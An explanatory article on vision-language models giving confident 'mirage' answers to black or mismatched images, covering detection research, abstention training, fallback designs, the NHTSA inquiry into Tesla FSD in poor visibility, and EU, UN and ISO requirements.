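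A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal values, was then tested on telling the two kinds of reply apart. It classified single replies correctly 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen. A probe that compared the two replies in a pair reached 92% and 77%. A working system normally has only one reply to judge, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for an alarm.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from regularities in the text, and in the other it forms false visual content internally and answers from that. If they are right, removing guessable questions from the training data would help only with the first kind. But they did not test this by changing the model's internal values, and their labels are uncertain because a model that guesses "normal" without an X-ray may also, when given one, have examined it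 properly and found it normal.

### Training a model to decline

The newest figures, published in October 2026, are in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* by Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, who tested ten open base models. They asked each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another X-ray), and a wrong image from a different field. Before extra training, the models answered 45% to 88% of the questions with a black or wrong image as if they had the right one.

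The researchers blame standard training, which pairs every question with a suitable image and never rewards the model for declining to answer. To test which examples help, they retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures. The first three columns of figures are mirage rates.

| Training examples | Black | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Good images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
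| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Good images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Good and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Good images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Good, black and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

The second row should worry a factory that adapts a purchased model using its own photographs, because training on good images alone made the model answer every question about a black image. Adding black images to the training set fixed this completely but did not help with wrong images. The examples did not include noise, so a builder who expects it should add noisy images and test them separately.

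The model also declined some good images. Across four training runs with the full method, which adds an earlier training stage, it declined between 3.5% and 25% of good images, with an average of 14.8%. On a belt with 10,000 good pictures a day, that average would send 1,480 nuts for inspection by hand.

A separate check can screen inputs without changing the model. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model that compares pictures with captions, to sort inputs into related to the question, unrelated, and blank or noisy. It sorted 83.5% of inputs correctly and reduced mirage rates across 14 models from 57–75% to 7.5%. A brightness limit is enough to catch black frames, but it can't detect that a sharp photograph is unrelated to the question.

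### Hallucination detectors that ignore the image

Some developers add a detector that scores how likely each object in a model's reply is to be made up. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven such detectors. They had models describe photographs and marked which objects were really there. Then they replaced each photograph with a blank grey image, kept the written description, and ran the detectors again. A detector that compares the words with the picture should do no better than chance on the grey image.

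In the main test model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, two detectors called SVAR and PAS kept nearly all of their performance. SVAR measures how much attention the model gives to the image as it writes a word, and PAS measures how much it gives to the words already written. Three other detectors fell to chance or below: the word's improbability, the spread of probabilities over possible words, and a score called internal confidence, which is meant to predict the object from the image alone.

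SVAR and PAS detect invented objects largely because models tend to invent them late in a description. Across six models, a detector that used only a word's position ranked an invented object above a real one 79.7% of the time. SVAR, which had the best average of the seven detectors, did so 81.3% of the time. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to mention the smallest objects first, invented objects appeared earlier and the performance of SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance.

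Detectors that rely on position are therefore poor candidates for a camera alarm. If a model gives the one-word answer "sound", that word is in first position, so the detector will rate it as unlikely to be invented whether or not the camera works. But the detectors that fell to chance haven't been shown to work as alarms either. The experiment measured how well each detector ranked the objects in a description, and a ranking can become random without the scores going up. The tester still has to measure how many replies to blank images each detector lets through at its usual threshold.

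### Prompts and scoring

Testers should start with the exact prompt that the product uses, including any line about attachments. They can then change one thing at a time, such as removing an instruction to answer directly. Ahmed and colleagues found that adding such an instruction raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45% to 90%. The prompt also should not require the model to choose exactly one option unless "unusable image" is one of the options.

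A test prompt shouldn't reveal that the image is missing unless the product will also do so. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was gone and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, so the warning changed how the model answered. Asking the model to decline when it lacks evidence is a legitimate safeguard, but it needs testing on good images as well. In a test by Ahmed and colleagues, one such instruction cut mirages to 7% but also made the model decline 38% of good images.

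The best test questions have answers the model can't guess, such as the serial number stamped on a nut. "Is there a dog in the picture?" is a poor question to ask about a black frame, because "no" is a correct answer.

For the inspection camera, a tester might score replies to a black frame like this:

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "The image is black, so I can't inspect the nut." | Pass |
| "I can't tell." | Withholds the answer but doesn't report the fault |
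| "The image is dark, but the nut looks sound." | Fail |
| "Probably sound." | Fail |

The judge that Asadi and colleagues used would not count "Probably sound" as a mirage, because the answer expresses uncertainty. That may be reasonable in a conversation, but the factory's gate would let the nut through on that answer.

Refusals are also easy to miscount as failures. Hong and Quan originally reported visual sycophancy in 75.9% of pairs, using a method that compared the probability of the model's own reply with that of a ready-made refusal. The model's own reply is nearly always more probable, even when it is a refusal, so the method mislabelled 4,299 refusals. Reading the replies lowered the figure to 28.1%.

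Automatic judges make mistakes, so people should check a sample of their verdicts. Ahmed and colleagues compared two judges with human labels for 420 replies. One judge knew what the image showed and the other saw only the reply. Both caught about 96% of the mirages, but only 60% of the replies flagged by the informed judge, and 48% of those flagged by the other, were really mirages. Differences in the questions and judges may explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B invented answers for 46% of black images in Hong and Quan's test and 74% in Ahmed and colleagues' test. A buyer comparing two models should run both through the same test rather than compare figures from different papers.

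## What should the system do after it rejects its input, and what do the rules require?

When the factory's detector rejects a black frame, the nut under the dead camera is still moving along the belt, so the factory needs to have decided in advance where to send the nut. The best fallback depends on what happens when the system gives no answer, so a hospital, a factory and a carmaker will choose differently.

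### Six fallbacks in three settings

The medical reader in this table is a program that looks for signs of disease in X-rays. The entries are judgements about typical systems, not measurements.

| Fallback | Medical reader | Factory line | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give no answer | Safe if a person then reads the X-ray | Safe if the gate diverts unlabelled nuts | Not enough, because the car is still moving |
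| Try again | Load the file again | Take a second picture while the nut is in view | The next frame arrives anyway |
| Use another sensor | Another scan may not answer the same question | A second camera can replace the first | Other cameras, radar or lidar may cover the gap |
| Slow down | Doesn't apply | Gives inspectors time to keep up | Shortens the stopping distance |
| Hand over to a person | A radiologist reads the X-ray | An inspector checks the nuts by hand | The driver takes the wheel |
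| Stop | Patients wait longer | The factory loses output | Dangerous in a traffic lane |

Giving no answer is safe only if the rest of the system treats a missing answer differently from a good one. Suppose the medical program sorts a hospital's X-rays by urgency, and one file arrives as a black image. If the program gives it no score and the work list puts unscored X-rays last, a patient with a collapsed lung may wait until evening. Unreadable X-rays should go near the top of the list or into a separate queue that a named person checks.

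Retrying takes little time and can fix a transfer that failed halfway. But if the stored file is itself black, retrying only adds delay, so the program should stop after two or three attempts and pass the case to a person. A new X-ray would give the patient another dose of radiation, so staff should first check whether the machine still holds the original.

A person can take over from the camera only if they can keep up with the belt. The inspection camera checks 10,000 nuts a day, or about 417 an hour. If an inspector can check 200 an hour by hand, an eight-hour night without the camera leaves more than 1,700 nuts unchecked. The factory could slow the belt to a little under half speed to match the inspector's pace. If no inspector is there overnight, it could pack the nuts in boxes marked "not inspected" and leave them for the day shift.

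A driver has to take over much faster than an inspector does. A driver who has been watching the road can take the wheel almost at once, but one who is reading a message first has to look up and work out what is happening. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres every second, so if the driver needs ten seconds, the car travels 300 metres without the failed camera.

### Why stopping is not always safe

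Stopping the belt is expensive but usually safe, although nuts that stop inside a hardening furnace will overheat. Cutting the power to a robot arm may make it drop what it is holding. The landing aircraft in Dario and colleagues' study cannot stop, so it has to fall back on the pilot or another way of finding the runway.

A car travelling at 108 km/h needs 7.5 seconds and about 110 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop. If every camera has failed and the car has no other sensors, it has to steer for that whole distance using its last good image. It may stay in its lane on a straight road but probably won't on a bend.

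A car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle, and the fog or low sun that blinded its cameras may also prevent the drivers behind from seeing it. Reaching the hard shoulder would be safer, but the car has to detect the shoulder to get there. A car that must always end up somewhere safe therefore needs a second way of sensing the road that is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the cameras.

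The system also needs a rule for returning to normal. If a car resumes normal driving after one good frame, a bad plug that ruins two frames a minute will make it switch in and out of its fallback all day. Requiring several seconds of good frames prevents the quickest switching. After repeated faults, the system should stay in its fallback until someone inspects the camera.

### Building caution into the network

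A network can also learn to choose to abstain. Kang and colleagues tried this because they had found that a network's outputs drift towards the best constant guess on unfamiliar images. If that guess is to abstain, the network will become more cautious on those images without a separate detector.

The networks learned to predict a reward for each possible action. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. The system chose the action with the highest predicted reward. If a label has a 95% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75, so labelling beats abstaining. Labelling and abstaining have the same expected reward when that chance is 80%.

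With ten equally common classes, a network that ignored its input could only predict the average reward for each action. That average is 0.1 − 4 × 0.9 = −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts fully to these constant predictions will abstain.

The predicted rewards moved towards these averages as the test images became stranger. Kang and colleagues describe the abstention results as surprisingly good, although they wanted to demonstrate the principle rather than build the best abstaining classifier. Like their other experiments, this one is only weak evidence about black frames or pure static.

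The same rewards can fail in a factory where defects are rare. This table gives the average reward for each action when the network ignores the picture.

| Share of defects in training | Always "no defect" | Always "defect" | Always abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Abstain |
| 1% | 0.95 | −3.95 | 0 | "No defect" |

If 1% of the nuts are defective, a network that reverts fully on a black frame will label it "no defect", just as an ordinary classifier would. To make abstaining the best constant guess, the builder would have to raise the penalty for a wrong label above 99 points. The system would then abstain unless it was at least 99% sure, which could send many good nuts to the bench. Balancing the two labels in training is simpler, but it makes the network expect more defects than the belt carries.

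Abstention also depends on the output reverting, and Kang and colleagues found cases where it doesn't, including images that an attacker had altered to fool the network. Running a black frame through the finished network once will show whether abstaining gets the highest predicted reward.

### How long should the system wait before it acts?

A fallback that causes little trouble on one bad frame can make a system unusable if it starts thousands of times a day. A camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 frames an hour. With a false-rejection rate of 5%, the detector would reject 5,400 good frames an hour, and if the fallback were braking, the car would brake for each one.

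If the errors were independent, acting only after five rejections in a row would reduce this to one false alarm about every 30 hours. But low sun that makes the detector reject one frame will probably make it reject the next.

Suppose the next good frame after a false rejection has an 80% chance of being rejected too, while the overall rate stays at 5%. The 5,400 rejections then come in about 1,080 bursts, 41% of which last five frames or more. The car gets about 440 false alarms an hour instead of one every 30 hours.

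The next table compares three rules under both assumptions. The delay is the extra time compared with acting on the first bad frame, for a detector that rejects every bad frame. The distance is for a car at 108 km/h.

| Rule | False alarms an hour, independent errors | False alarms an hour, errors in bursts | Added delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every rejection | 5,400 | 5,400 | None | None |
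| Five in a row | 0.03 | About 440 | 0.13 seconds | 4 metres |
| Thirty in a row | Practically none | 1.7 | 0.97 seconds | 29 metres |

An alarm that waits for 30 bad frames in a row can be slow, because a detector that misses 10% of bad frames will keep restarting the count. If those misses are independent, the alarm comes after 226 frames on average, or 7.5 seconds, compared with less than a second if the detector misses none. A rule such as "25 of the last 30 frames" tolerates a few misses and avoids most of this delay.

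The 80% is invented, and a builder has to measure the real figure. That requires hours of ordinary video that includes tunnels, wet roads and sunsets, because a shuffled collection of single photographs would lack the pattern that causes the trouble.

The system can use different rules for different responses. It can ignore a rejected frame immediately and rely on the previous one for a tenth of a second, since that does little harm if the rejection was false. Slowing down or calling the driver should require stronger evidence. For a full stop, the builder might require a low detector score plus either a missing signal or a failed checksum.

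### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

US regulators are examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system in which late warnings may have contributed to crashes. FSD drives the car while the driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It added a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the camera images aren't clear enough.

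The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, opened an inquiry covering about 2.4 million cars in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged drove into conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's opening document (2026), which has the same title, says the alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed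 further crashes with missing or late warnings. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Glare and fog usually corrupt an image without making it meaningless. A picture partly washed out by the sun may still show the lane markings, and one taken in fog may show the nearest car but not the next. The case is therefore weak evidence about how a Tesla would handle a black frame. A dead camera should be easier to detect, because the system doesn't have to judge how much of the road it can still see. But in both situations the system has to detect the problem and warn the driver, who then has to take over, and a warning just before impact comes too late for that.

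Tesla began developing an update to its detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but probably not the other six.

The count of nine crashes doesn't show how common the problem is. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it also needs to know how far the cars drove. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) asks Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024.

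Much of the letter asks for what a tester of any camera system would want:

- the time from when an obstruction first comes into view until the system recognizes it, and from then until it alerts the driver or disengages
- the conditions that the system cannot recognize at all
- the number of correct and incorrect detections, and the thresholds behind them
- how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training and test data contained
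- any changes that reduced false braking, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards

The question about false braking matters because a maker can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence, but the system can then detect real faults later or not at all. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A driver who is looking away may miss a silent yellow message, even if the detector works perfectly.

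Tesla says the driver remains responsible. Its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the manual, tells drivers to be ready to take over at all times and warns that low light, direct sun or fog "can significantly degrade performance". Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* says that if a camera is blocked, the touchscreen shows an alert, and the feature may then work less well or become unavailable.

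These warnings are clear, but they help only if the driver realizes that the cameras are not working well. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known this, or may not have known that they had to intervene. Its letter also quotes public statements that conflict with the warnings, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions".

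According to NHTSA's closing summary of the first inquiry (2026), Tesla also described a new "direct photon-counting" capability in April 2025 and said that it eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Even a complete fix for glare would not solve the degradation from fog and dust.

Whether cameras alone are enough is a separate dispute. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Musk conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than information, so cameras alone were safer. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

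Musk's argument is reasonable to a degree if a car has to combine both sensors all the time, because a false radar echo can make it brake unnecessarily. The argument is weaker when radar is only a fallback, because the alternative is then a camera that can't see. NHTSA has asked for all the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of cameras. Electrek infers from the title that the document shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but this is a guess, since Tesla has not published the document.

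Much of Tesla's detailed defence is confidential. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that publishing the marked parts of its first answer would help competitors. A later answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about false braking, driver alerts and "Radar Saves Us". The engineering analysis was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, and the defect remains an allegation.

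### What laws and standards require

In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA relies on its general power to investigate safety defects and doesn't accuse the company of failing a set test for blinded cameras. The agency asks Tesla whether it intends to recall cars for each relevant change. US carmakers certify their own cars, so regulators often examine a fault like this only after crashes.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans. A dead camera is clearly a fault, but the article leaves the choice of fallback to the developer and sets no limit on false acceptances or on the delay before an alarm.

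Article 14 also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. For the factory belt that may mean a stop button, but for a moving vehicle the developer first has to work out what a safe state is.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. A medical reader would normally fall in the second group. The inspection camera probably isn't high-risk if it only sorts nuts, but it might be if it also stopped a machine when a worker's hand came too close. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

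In countries that apply it, UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars with automated lane keeping, which drive themselves on suitable roads without the driver having to watch constantly. It requires the system to check itself for failures. The system must also detect conditions that shorten its view and compensate for them, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver.

If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally slows it to a stop within its lane. It must wait at least ten seconds first, unless a severe failure requires immediate action. The braking should stay at or below 4 metres per second squared, the rate in the earlier example. Carmakers therefore have to plan for the car to keep control for some time after a sensor fails. FSD (Supervised) is a different kind of system because its driver has to supervise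 throughout, and the US doesn't apply these UN regulations.

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are more detailed but voluntary, unless a contract or regulator requires them. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design can't cope with the situation, such as when a working camera faces the sun. ISO 26262 covers faults in car electronics, such as a broken cable. The network may receive a white picture in both cases, but a maker could satisfy one standard and still handle the other kind of failure badly.

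ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It treats a trained model's wrong outputs as a separate source of danger, alongside hardware faults and development errors. That fits the case of a network that responds to a camera fault by confidently giving a black frame a dangerous label.

Neither Article 15 nor Regulation No. 157 prescribes a test with black frames, static or other meaningless images, and the published scopes of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 don't mention one. Regulation No. 157 comes closest, because its audit lets the approval authority simulate a failure in an individual unit, which could be a camera, and watch how the system reacts.

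The result would depend heavily on which failure the inspector simulates. If the inspector unplugs the camera, a simple time-out can detect the loss, and the car may pass without examining a picture. If the inspector keeps the camera connected but feeds in black frames, the car passes only if something checks the content. Repeating one old road picture with fresh frame numbers and timestamps would be even harder to detect, because the link checks and a single-image detector would both accept it.
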